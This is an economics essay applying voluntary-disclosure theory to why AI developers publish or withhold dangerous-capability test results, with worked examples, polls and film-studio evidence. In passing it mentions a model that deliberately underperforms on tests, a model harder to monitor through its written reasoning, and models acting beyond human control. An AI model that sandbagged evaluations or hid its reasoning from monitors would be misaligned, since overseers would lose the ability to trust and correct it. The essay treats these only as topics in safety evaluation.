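# Why AI developers withhold dangerous-capability results: what disclosure theory predicts when developers and the public disagree

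## What developers test, what they publish and who reacts

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help cause serious harm, and they mostly decide for themselves how much of the results to publish. Economists have long studied choices like this, in which one party holds evidence and another reacts to what it is shown. Theories of voluntary disclosure deal with when the holder will show the evidence, and theories of information design deal with how much detail it will show. Textbook versions usually assume that both parties start with the same beliefs, but AI developers and the public often start with different ones, which changes some of the predictions.

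### Tests and system cards

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided tests of AI models into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or acting beyond human control. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

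The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such evaluation, which OpenAI ran on a model it released in September 2026. The test has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, written and reviewed by PhD-level virologists. Each question describes an experiment in detail and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, had tried them on 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI had trained it to refuse some questions, and counting its refusals as correct raised the score to 63.11%.

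These results don't prove that a beginner with Astra could make a pathogen, because the questions test only one obstacle, novices' lack of hands-on troubleshooting skill. OpenAI ran three other tests of the same obstacle, and Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI rated the model "High" for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats.

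A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's card covers topics from jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) to the findings of outside testers. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and below "High" for the ability to improve AI systems, and warned that the model's scores are a lower bound, since better prompting or tools might reveal more capability. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short version for general readers, lists the Critical rating first among its seven points and includes an admission that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the model before it. Any theory of why developers withhold results has to be consistent with OpenAI publishing these.

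Outside organizations also test developers' models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network with no planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. People who accept the result can therefore still disagree about the danger if they disagree about whether to trust the safeguards.

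### Ways of not publishing

A developer with an unwelcome result, or one it expects to be unwelcome, has several options short of lying.

- Silence: it runs the test and publishes nothing, not even that the test took place.
- Delay: the result appears, but after the release it might have influenced. The cause is often dull. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.
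- A broad label: the developer publishes a category such as "High" or "below threshold" in place of the underlying result. Economists call this coarsening. Totals can coarsen as well. OpenAI's card has Astra solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges set by the security firm Irregular, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the same tests appear by difficulty, and there success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top class.
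- Redaction: the developer publishes the result with parts cut out. OpenAI reported that Astra, working alone, built an attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours and needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release. It withheld the browser's name and the workings of the attack, because systems might still be unpatched.
- Never running the test, or running it too weakly to find anything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get so little access and time that they may miss capabilities a model has.

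Readers of a system card can see a label or a redaction and ask about the result behind it. If the card doesn't mention a result at all, they can't tell whether the developer withheld it or never ran the test. Some withholding protects people, because a full account of the browser attack would have helped attackers. The harder cases are those where a developer withholds a result or describes it vaguely because of how people would react.

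### Who reacts, and to what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments receive everything, while other developers and independent experts receive the material on risks and safeguards without the commercially sensitive details. A public system card gives all readers the same information. Journalists and the general public read it or read about it, and rivals learn from it what is now possible. To customers, a model that excels at finding security flaws is both alarming and useful. Regulators may restrict a model or warn others about it. Constantin reported that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

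Developers care about these readers. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies use outside evaluations to persuade governments and other stakeholders that a model is safe enough to release, and that they risk harming their reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public.

The resulting pressure takes two forms, which push disclosure in opposite directions. Pressure over danger is criticism, restriction or lost business that grows with how dangerous the public believes the model to be. It gives a developer with a high score a reason to withhold it. Pressure over secrecy is criticism or threatened regulation for not publishing, and it gives the same developer a reason to publish. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped, and a frightening result would presumably strengthen that wish. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age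 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Supporting standards isn't quite the same as demanding publication, but a company that refuses to show its results is in a weak position to resist such standards.

### Disagreement in both directions

Americans are generally more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In an earlier Pew comparison, 51% of adults and 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited, according to a news summary (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Pew surveyed the 5,410 adults in that comparison in August 2024. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI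 Index, also reports a gap, with 84% of experts and 44% of US adults expecting AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years.

However, people's excitement about AI is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is. Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, another summary of the Pew study, reports that similar shares of the two groups want more control and regulation of AI. The public is also more sceptical than experts about what AI will soon be able to do. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 2037 for the public.

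So a person can fear AI in general more than a developer does and still underrate the model that the developer has just tested. OpenAI's assessment of Astra can therefore seem less worried or more worried than the public's, depending on the comparison. The company put the model at its Critical level for cyberattacks but released it because it judged its safeguards sufficient. To many of the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll who are concerned about a threat to human survival, OpenAI will look like a less worried developer, one that thinks its model is less dangerous than the public does. But someone who expects AI to fail at day-long software tasks until 2037 would probably have guessed a lower cyber rating than OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI the more worried developer on that point. Specialists can also underestimate what models can do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy,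 "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

"The public" also includes groups with different views. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. People who turn up to discuss the subject may be more worried still. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience surveyed before the event put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent at 50.5% on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience was self-selected, the wording differed and the surveys were more than two years apart, so the figures can't represent the country, but the people who turn up tend to be the ones who put pressure on developers.

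These questions are all about AI in general, not about how dangerous Astra is, and a respondent who is "concerned" may never have heard of Astra. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked experts and the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, did not tie the question to a particular model. The answers also depend on wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's, though negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. These pollsters also did not measure how much a published test result would change anyone's view. The size and direction of the disagreement about any given model are therefore guesses.

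### A simple model of the choice

The theory represents beliefs as probabilities. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they assign after seeing it. Suppose the public thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model is dangerous and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The test flags the new model, and the developer publishes the result. Out of 100 such models, the public expects 40 to be dangerous, of which the test flags 32, and 60 to be safe, of which it flags 12. The public's posterior is therefore 32 out of 44, or 73%. The same calculation from the developer's prior gives 8 out of 26, or 31%. Both probabilities have risen substantially, but the public and the developer still disagree.

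The developer and the public have what economists call differing priors when they disagree openly, each knowing the other's initial beliefs and neither holding hidden evidence. In the more familiar case, the developer is calmer because it has seen something the public hasn't.

The decision to publish is easier to model if an evaluation gives a danger score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes-or-no flag. The developer sees the score and either publishes it or says nothing. The public then updates its beliefs about the score, and pressure over danger equals the average score it now expects. Silence may also add pressure over secrecy.

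Disclosure here is verifiable, meaning the developer can withhold a result but cannot fake it. That is a fair approximation where outsiders run similar tests, as AISI and SecureBio did, because they could expose a made-up number. It is not exact, because a score can depend on how refusals are counted. On another of OpenAI's biology tests, with a warning line at 80%, Astra scored 63.33% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI published both figures, but a developer could publish only the lower one, which is below the warning line, without lying.

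Suppose the public's prior average is 50 and, for the moment, that the public infers nothing from silence. A developer with a score of 70 faces pressure of 70 if it publishes and 50 if it doesn't, so it withholds. If secrecy itself adds 25 points of pressure, the developer faces 75 by staying silent, so it publishes. In general, a developer publishes whenever its score is lower than the sum of the average the public expects after silence and the pressure over secrecy.

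The next questions are which results the developer withholds, what the public can infer from silence, and where the developer's own judgement enters. In the example without pressure over secrecy, only a developer with a score above 50 would have gained from silence. The developer's judgement plays no part in the comparison just made, because pressure depends on what the public believes. A developer with a score of 70 makes the same comparison whether it privately thinks the model is harmless or terrifying. Its judgement can matter only if it cares about something besides pressure, such as whether the public's reaction is the right one, or if it must choose before it knows the score.

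## Why silence should be read as bad news, and whether people read it so

In the example above, a developer with a danger score of 70 gained from silence only because the public kept expecting a score of 50. People who thought about the developer's motives would expect a higher score, because developers with low scores are happy to publish them and one that publishes nothing probably has a high score. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each followed this reasoning to its conclusion and found that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by withholding information.

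### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and buyers know that he knows. He may be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

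A developer wants its number to look small, not large, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose that a model's danger score can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, that the public thinks each equally likely, and that the pressure on the developer equals the score the public expects. If developers stayed silent whatever their scores, the public would expect a 3. A developer with a 1 or a 2 could then reduce the pressure by publishing. But if those developers publish, silence can come only from a 3, a 4 or a 5, and the public should expect a 4. That gives a developer with a 3 a reason to publish too, and so on:

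| Scores that stay silent | Score the public expects after silence | Who would gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | nobody |

Economists call this chain of inference unravelling. At the end of the chain, a developer with a 5 faces the same pressure whether it publishes or not. Even slight added pressure over secrecy would then lead it to publish, while any disadvantage to publishing would keep it silent.

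People can reason through these steps without observing a series of releases. Grossman emphasised that his buyers need no past experience with the seller, because they can work out which sellers would gain by saying nothing. In principle, then, the argument also applies to a new company's first model.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion without going through the cases one at a time. In his proof, applied here to danger scores, a developer can always publish, so it never has to accept more pressure than its true score. If the public reasons correctly, the scores it expects, averaged over all the scores a model might have received, must equal the true average, which here is 3. If no developer faces more pressure than its score, and average pressure equals the average score, then no developer can face less than its score either, so silence can't reduce the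 pressure on anyone.

Milgrom called the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". He also worked out what could happen if buyers have time for only a few of the seller's facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyers assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A developer that had run ten tests, and whose readers would look at only three results, would publish the three lowest danger scores. Careful readers would assume that the other seven scores were at least as high as the highest of those three. System cards are long, so this version may be more realistic than the apples example. It doesn't fit everything developers do, though. OpenAI opened its short *Safety overview* with the Critical rating, when it could have picked a more reassuring fact.

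### What the argument assumes

Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, studied firms that decide whether to reveal how risky they are. This resembles a developer's choice because low risk is the good news in both cases. They list the main assumptions behind unravelling: buyers know that the seller has the information, the seller can communicate it credibly and at no cost, and both sides interpret it the same way. Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that the seller always wants to look better (for a developer, safer) and that buyers infer bad news from silence.

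The theory assumes that buyers know what the seller has information about, which is a strong assumption. Milgrom acknowledged that buyers in his model can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of system cards can sometimes do something similar. If OpenAI's next card left out the virology test on which Astra scored 55.78%, anyone who compared the two cards would notice, but outsiders would not notice the absence of a test that OpenAI had never mentioned.

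Grossman also pointed out that buyers can ask for the facts they need when only a few matter, but a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. An AI model is like a house in this respect, because a journalist can ask for a virology score but not for the score on a test that no outsider has thought of.

Grossman also warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly. Publishing a score costs a developer almost nothing, but publishing enough detail for others to check it can help attackers, as a full account of Astra's browser attack would have done. His result therefore applies better to headline scores than to the evidence behind them.

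Developers also don't always want to look safer, since a high score on a hacking test can attract customers. A silent developer might be hiding a high score from the public or a low one from its customers, so people can't be sure what to infer.

If all the assumptions held, developers would publish their results without a law requiring it. Grossman concluded that such a law is unnecessary for sellers whose disclosures cost nothing, but urged "extreme caution" in extending that conclusion to sellers whose disclosures do cost something.

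### Why disagreement about the danger doesn't stop unravelling

Unravelling can still happen when developers and the public start from very different beliefs, as long as they interpret results in the same way, meaning that they agree about which results are worse. Milgrom defined one piece of news as more favourable than another if it would leave anyone more optimistic, whatever they had believed beforehand, unless they were already certain. He proved that news meets this definition exactly when it is relatively more likely than the other news to come from a better product rather than a worse one.

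The yes-or-no test in the previous section meets this standard. A dangerous model is four times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, and a safe model is four times as likely as a dangerous one to get a clear result. A flag raises the public's probability of danger from 40% to 73% and the developer's from 10% to 31%. A clear result lowers them to 14% and about 3%. The public and the developer disagree about how likely danger is, but both regard a flag as bad news.

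The developer can now choose whether to publish. If the public inferred nothing from silence, its probability of danger would stay at 40%, so a developer with a clear result would publish to bring it down to 14%. Only a developer whose model had been flagged would then stay silent. After silence, the public should therefore put the danger at 73%, the same as if the developer had published the flag. This calculation doesn't use the developer's own probabilities of 10% and 31%.

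The five-score example unravels to the same result, in fewer steps, when the public is more fearful. Suppose people give a 10% chance to each of the scores 1 and 2, 20% to a 3, and 30% to each of 4 and 5. Before any inference they expect 3.6 instead of 3, so developers with a 1, a 2 or a 3 all publish at the first step. People then expect a silent developer to have 4.5 on average, so a developer with a 4 publishes too, and people infer that any developer still silent has a 5. The developer may have thought low scores much more likely than the public did, but that guess stops mattering once it has the actual score.

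If a developer cares only about pressure, unravelling doesn't require it to agree with the public about which results are worse, only to predict the public's reaction correctly. For example, some suspicious readers might take a very low score as a sign that the model deliberately underperformed. Even if the developer found this absurd, it would still have to rank its possible results by how those readers would react, and unravelling would follow the readers' ranking.

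So the developer's private judgement still doesn't affect what it discloses, as in the earlier example with a score of 70, even now that the public draws inferences from silence. Similarly, Milgrom's salesman earns a commission that depends on how much the buyer purchases, so his opinion of the product doesn't affect what he shows. If developers who were less worried withheld more than others with the same results and audience, they would have to be pursuing something besides lower pressure.

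The earlier exceptions still apply. A developer may want the public's reaction to fit the danger, or it may have to choose before it has a result. In the second case, a less worried developer will expect lower scores.

A developer's opinion also matters when it rests on hidden evidence. Suppose the developer puts the danger at 10% because of an earlier test that the public has never seen. The disagreement then comes at least partly from different information, so the public would learn something from the developer's opinion. If the developer can publish the earlier test, unravelling applies to it too. A company that withholds evidence it calls reassuring should expect people to conclude that the evidence is weak.

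### Experiments on reading silence

In real markets, sellers often keep quiet about quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, discusses why sellers don't all disclose, as the unraveling argument predicts they would. Their silence may be partly due to publication costs, or to buyers' doubts about whether the seller has any information. Buyers may also fail to infer low quality from silence.

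Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and decided whether to disclose it. Another, the receiver, had to respond to the disclosure or to the sender's silence. The researchers also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers what they believed.

Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling began but didn't finish. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their actions closely matched the beliefs they stated, which suggests that the beliefs themselves were too trusting.

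Even a minority of trusting people changes what a developer should do. In the example with five equally likely scores, suppose a quarter of the public infers nothing from silence and so expects a 3, while everyone else correctly infers a 5. Suppose also that pressure equals the average expectation. A developer with a 5 then faces pressure of 4.5 if it stays silent (a quarter of 3 plus three-quarters of 5) and 5 if it publishes, so it withholds. A developer with a 4 still publishes, because 4 is less than 4.5.

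If trusting people make up 60% of the public, a developer with a 4 also withholds. The sceptics know that silence could mean a 4 or a 5, so they expect 4.5. The trusting people still expect 3, which makes the average 3.6. The developer with a 5 gains most, partly because even the sceptics can't tell it apart from the developer with a 4. A developer with a 3 publishes in both cases.

### Films that studios kept from critics

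Film studios usually show a film to critics early enough for reviews to be out by opening day. When they don't, filmgoers have to decide without reviews. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) examined 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics. According to the unravelling argument, audiences should have assumed that these films were very bad, and the studios should have gained nothing by withholding them.

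The unreviewed films earned 20% to 30% more in the United States than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. The comparison took account of critics' ratings (which appeared later for the unreviewed films), budgets, advertising, the number of cinemas, genre and many other factors. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), the original account of the study, put the difference at 10% to 30%.

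Audiences seem to have been disappointed. Users of the film site IMDb rated the unreviewed films about half a point lower, out of ten, than other films of comparable quality. The unreviewed films' earnings advantage was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available. An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales. This suggests that people had expected too much of the unreviewed films, and that the advantage shrank once they could find out what critics thought.

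These are correlations. Studios chose which films to withhold, and presumably chose those they expected to do well without reviews. An awful film with a brilliant trailer would be a good candidate, and its success would owe more to the trailer than to the missing reviews. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this, reasoning that a studio with such a trailer would spend heavily on showing it. They found that withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets earned less than other withheld films. That is evidence against the trailer explanation, but it doesn't rule out explanations based on other things that studios knew about their films and the researchers didn't.

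Brown and colleagues also estimated how many steps of inference each side took. In their model, a filmgoer who takes no steps expects an unreviewed film to be average, or 50 on the critics' scale of 0 to 100. A filmgoer who takes one step realises that studios would withhold only films below 50, and so expects 25. For 2000 to 2005, the best estimate was that filmgoers took 1.6 steps on average, equivalent to expecting about 25, while the withheld films averaged 13. For 2006 to 2009, the best estimate was that filmgoers took no steps and so expected 50, while the withheld films averaged 24.

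A rival model, in which audiences assumed the worst of every withheld film, implied that withholding would reduce a film's revenue by 10% in the first period and about 8% in the second, but withheld films actually earned 6% and 30% more. The model with limited reasoning implied gains of 11% and 18%. Its overall fit was only slightly better than the rival's because studios withheld few films, so most of the data concerned films they did not withhold.

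The gains from withholding appear to have grown, when they should have shrunk if audiences had been learning. Studios responded by keeping more films from critics, raising the share from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues think studios at first gave audiences too much credit, then noticed that withheld films often did fine. Audiences may have learned more slowly because new young filmgoers kept joining them, though the researchers call this speculation.

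### From filmgoers to readers of system cards

The laboratory players and filmgoers were not judging AI models, and readers of system cards may well be more sceptical. Some, such as journalists, regulators and outside evaluators, read the cards for work. If one of them notices a missing score, millions of people can hear about it without opening the card. In the example with five scores, news coverage that cut the trusting share of the public from 60% to 25% would be enough to make a developer with a score of 4 publish it. A column on the economics site VoxEU similarly recommends that policymakers help consumers "understand the sound of silence".

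Specialists also get more feedback than the laboratory receivers did. A handful of companies release the leading models, and they release them often. When outsiders later test a model, as AISI did with both versions of Astra, anyone keeping track can compare the results with what the developer chose to publish. After a few releases, they should have a fair idea of what a particular company's silence tends to mean.

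But the film industry had specialists too. Critics had every reason to complain when a studio shut them out, yet studios still seem to have profited from withholding films from them. Brown and colleagues suspect that many filmgoers didn't know whether critics had seen a film in advance. The public is even less likely to know that one score is missing from a long technical report. It also gets worse feedback. Filmgoers find out that a film is bad within a couple of hours, but someone who wrongly assumes that an AI model is harmless may never find out, either because nobody misuses it or because nobody traces the harm back to it.

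Developers are better placed to learn than the public because they can watch the reaction to every card they publish, much as studios could watch the box office. Senders in the laboratory also judged their receivers accurately on average. Brown and colleagues expect the same pattern in other industries where a few sellers can learn from experience while their customers come and go. If silence reduces pressure on developers, they will probably discover this before the public realises what they are withholding.

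General distrust of AI companies partly makes up for this. A person who assumes the worst of any AI company reacts to silence as a careful reasoner would, even without working through the reasoning. But that person might react just as badly to a published low score, in which case the developer gains little by publishing. Distrust produces unravelling only if people judge silence more harshly than good results, which requires them to know which results to expect. They are most likely to know this for tests that developers have reported before or that outsiders run themselves. For example, AISI could publish its own result for a hacking test that OpenAI left out of a card, but if OpenAI dropped a test that only its own staff had seen, even the specialists would not know to ask about it.

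## How withholding survives: costs of publishing and doubt that a result exists

Film studios gained from withholding films from critics because many filmgoers inferred too little from the missing reviews. A developer can gain from withholding a result even when everyone reasons perfectly, if publishing itself would harm it or if people aren't sure it has a result to publish. In either case, the developer publishes results below some level of danger and withholds the rest.

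To find that level, suppose the danger score runs from 0 to 1 and the public thinks every value is equally likely. Pressure over danger again equals the public's expected score, which is 0.5 before the public learns anything.

### A fixed cost of publishing

In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) presents a simple version of his 1983 model, in which a firm incurs a fixed cost whenever it discloses information. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, describes this cost as the harm to a firm's prospects when competitors, shareholders, employees or others use the information.

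If publishing has a cost c and developers withhold every score above a threshold t, the withheld scores are spread evenly between t and 1, so the public expects a silent developer's score to be (1 + t)/2. A developer with a score of exactly t must do equally well by publishing or withholding, so t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c.

When the cost of publishing is 0.1, developers withhold scores above 0.8, the worst 20%, and the public correctly expects a score of 0.9 after silence. A developer with a score of 0.85 is better than the public expects, but publishing would reduce the pressure on it by only 0.05, which is less than the cost. Without the cost, it would publish and the unravelling would continue.

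Larger costs can keep developers with fairly good results from publishing. If the cost is 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.4, and a developer with a score of 0.45 says nothing although its model is safer than average. At a cost of 0.5, nobody publishes. Zhu likewise notes that investors can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or news that isn't good enough to justify the cost.

Pressure over secrecy offsets the cost of publishing. If silence brings an extra 0.06 of pressure and publishing costs 0.1, the net cost of publishing is 0.04, and developers withhold the worst 8% of results. Once the pressure over secrecy reaches 0.1, they publish everything.

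Developers as a group gain nothing from paying these costs because, by Milgrom's averaging argument, pressure over danger averages 0.5 whatever they publish. When publishing costs 0.1, 80% of developers pay to do it, which raises the average burden to 0.58. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. Without such a commitment, a developer that gets a low score will want to publish it.

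### Doubt that a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended this idea. A manager with bad news can stay silent and hope to pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove having none.

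Suppose there is a probability p that the developer has a result, and that publishing costs nothing. Silence can now come from two groups:

- developers without a result, who make up 1 − p of the total and whose models have an average danger of 0.5;
- developers with a score above t, who make up p(1 − t) of the total and whose average is (1 + t)/2.

After silence, the public expects a score equal to the two averages weighted by group size, which is (1 − pt²)/(2(1 − pt)). A developer at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and withholding when this expected score equals t, which simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

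| Probability that a result exists | Threshold | Share of existing results withheld | Developers hiding a result, for each one that has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 9 |

We can check the middle row with an example of 1,000 developers. A hundred have no result, and their models average 0.5. Of the other 900, the 24% with scores above 0.76 withhold them. That is 216 developers, with an average score of 0.88. The average over all 316 silent developers is (100 × 0.5 + 216 × 0.88)/316, or 0.76, so a developer with that score gains nothing by switching between publishing and withholding.

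A little doubt about whether developers have results allows more withholding than one might expect. Even when 99% of developers have a result, 9% of those results stay hidden, and nine in ten silent developers are hiding one. As p approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5. People who think a test very unlikely learn almost nothing from silence, so a developer that did run the test can withhold any score that is worse than average.

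Unlike a publishing cost, doubt that a result exists never leads a developer to withhold a better-than-average score. When both are present, with a cost of 0.1 and a 90% chance that a result exists, developers withhold about 35% of results, compared with 20% for the cost alone and 24% for the doubt alone. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) analyses this combination in a more general model and finds that a threshold exists however high the cost.

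For AI developers, p is close to 1 for tests they have reported before and much lower for tests outsiders don't know about. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that developers can choose what goes into a model card. The doubt model suggests they would be most selective about unfamiliar tests, which may include tests for newly discovered dangers.

Jung and Kwon also considered what happens when investors learn bad news from someone else. A silent manager may then disclose information to show that matters aren't as bad as investors fear, which reveals that the manager had been withholding it. In the example with p = 0.9, a developer with a score of 0.8 stays silent because the public expects only 0.76. If an outside test raised that expectation to 0.85, the developer would publish. A developer that publishes a reassuring result just after an outsider's alarming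 one may therefore have had that result for some time.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a firm is silent because disclosure is costly or because they can't be sure it has anything to disclose. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, observe that a firm that redacts a contract evidently has the information, so a disclosure cost is the more likely explanation. In their model where investors doubt that the manager has information, better-informed investors induce more disclosure because they are better at detecting whether a silent manager knows something. People who follow AI testing closely could likewise induce a developer to disclose more.

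### A more fearful public

The public's beliefs also affect the threshold. Suppose people think the likelihood of a score is proportional to its size, so that they expect 0.67 before seeing a result. With p = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.76 to 0.85, and a developer with a score of 0.8 now publishes. It gains less by passing for an untested developer because the public thinks worse of untested models. Smith proves a general version of this for firms, which disclose worse news when investors have lower expectations across the board. If publishing has a cost of 0.1 and the public has no doubt that a result exists, the same change in beliefs raises the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.81.

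A less worried developer facing this public uses the same threshold of 0.85, but expects fewer of its scores to exceed 0.85 than the public does. If it thinks all scores are equally likely, it expects to hide 15% of its results, while the public expects it to hide 27%. So the two sides can disagree about how much the developer hides even when they agree about its policy.

### Pressure from belief and pressure from publication

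In these models, whether a more hostile public makes developers more secretive depends on what people are reacting to. Suppose the public becomes twice as sensitive to danger, so that pressure is twice the score it expects. A developer that publishes a 0.9 now faces pressure of 1.8 instead of 0.9. The pressure on a silent developer, which depends on what people infer from the silence, also doubles. Without a publishing cost or doubt that a result exists, developers still publish everything. With doubt, the threshold stays where it was, because doubling the pressure from both publishing and silence doesn't change which is lower.

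Publication can also create pressure of its own, because journalists and campaigners can quote a published score. People who infer from a company's silence that its model probably scores about 0.9 may be just as worried, but they have no document to cite at a hearing. This extra pressure is a cost of publishing, and like any such cost it can keep developers silent.

The two kinds of pressure can have opposite effects on withholding. With a headline cost of 0.1, developers withhold the worst 20% of results. If the public becomes twice as sensitive to danger while the headline cost stays the same, the condition at the threshold becomes 2t + 0.1 = 1 + t, so developers withhold only the worst 10%. A developer with a score of 0.85 would now publish, because it has more to gain by proving that its result isn't worse.

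Verrecchia thought of political reactions as a disclosure cost too. In a passage from his 1983 paper quoted in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), he suggested that managers in "certain politically sensitive industries, such as the oil industry" may be reluctant to disclose favourable accounts. In his example good financial news provokes the reaction, whereas for an AI developer an alarming score is more likely to provoke it. This difference needn't change the threshold. If scores below 0.5 cost nothing to publish and higher ones cost 0.1, the threshold is still 0.8, because developers with scores below 0.5 would publish even at a cost of 0.1.

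The cost of publishing the worst results matters more. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that positive costs don't always prevent full disclosure, especially if they vary with the result. Suppose that publishing costs 0.2 for a harmless model and that the cost falls steadily as danger rises, reaching zero at a score of 1. That could happen if a shocking result would cause the same uproar whether it was published or inferred from silence. A developer with a score of 0.9 then faces 0.92 if it publishes (its score plus a cost of 0.02), against 0.95 if it stays silent along with the developers that have worse results. Publishing is also better at every other score below 1, so unravelling leads to full disclosure.

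Nobody has measured how much of the pressure on AI developers comes from publication itself. OpenAI's decision to publish Astra's Critical rating suggests that the company could tolerate the bad headlines in that case, but outsiders were also testing the model, and the public might soon have found out even if OpenAI had stayed silent.

### Secrecy for security reasons

Developers keep some results secret for reasons unrelated to their reputation. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has run a test, but one result in ten must stay secret for security reasons unrelated to its danger score. The public can't tell which silent developers had no choice. Smith notes that the uninformed manager in Dye's model could equally be a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it. The algebra is therefore the same as with p = 0.9, and developers that are free to publish withhold scores above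 0.76.

Of 1,000 results, developers withhold 100 for security and another 216 because the scores are bad. More than two-thirds of the secrecy is strategic, even though the public has reasoned correctly throughout. This also hurts honest developers that really can't publish. One with a score of 0.2 faces pressure of 0.76, because the public can't tell it apart from the others that withhold results.

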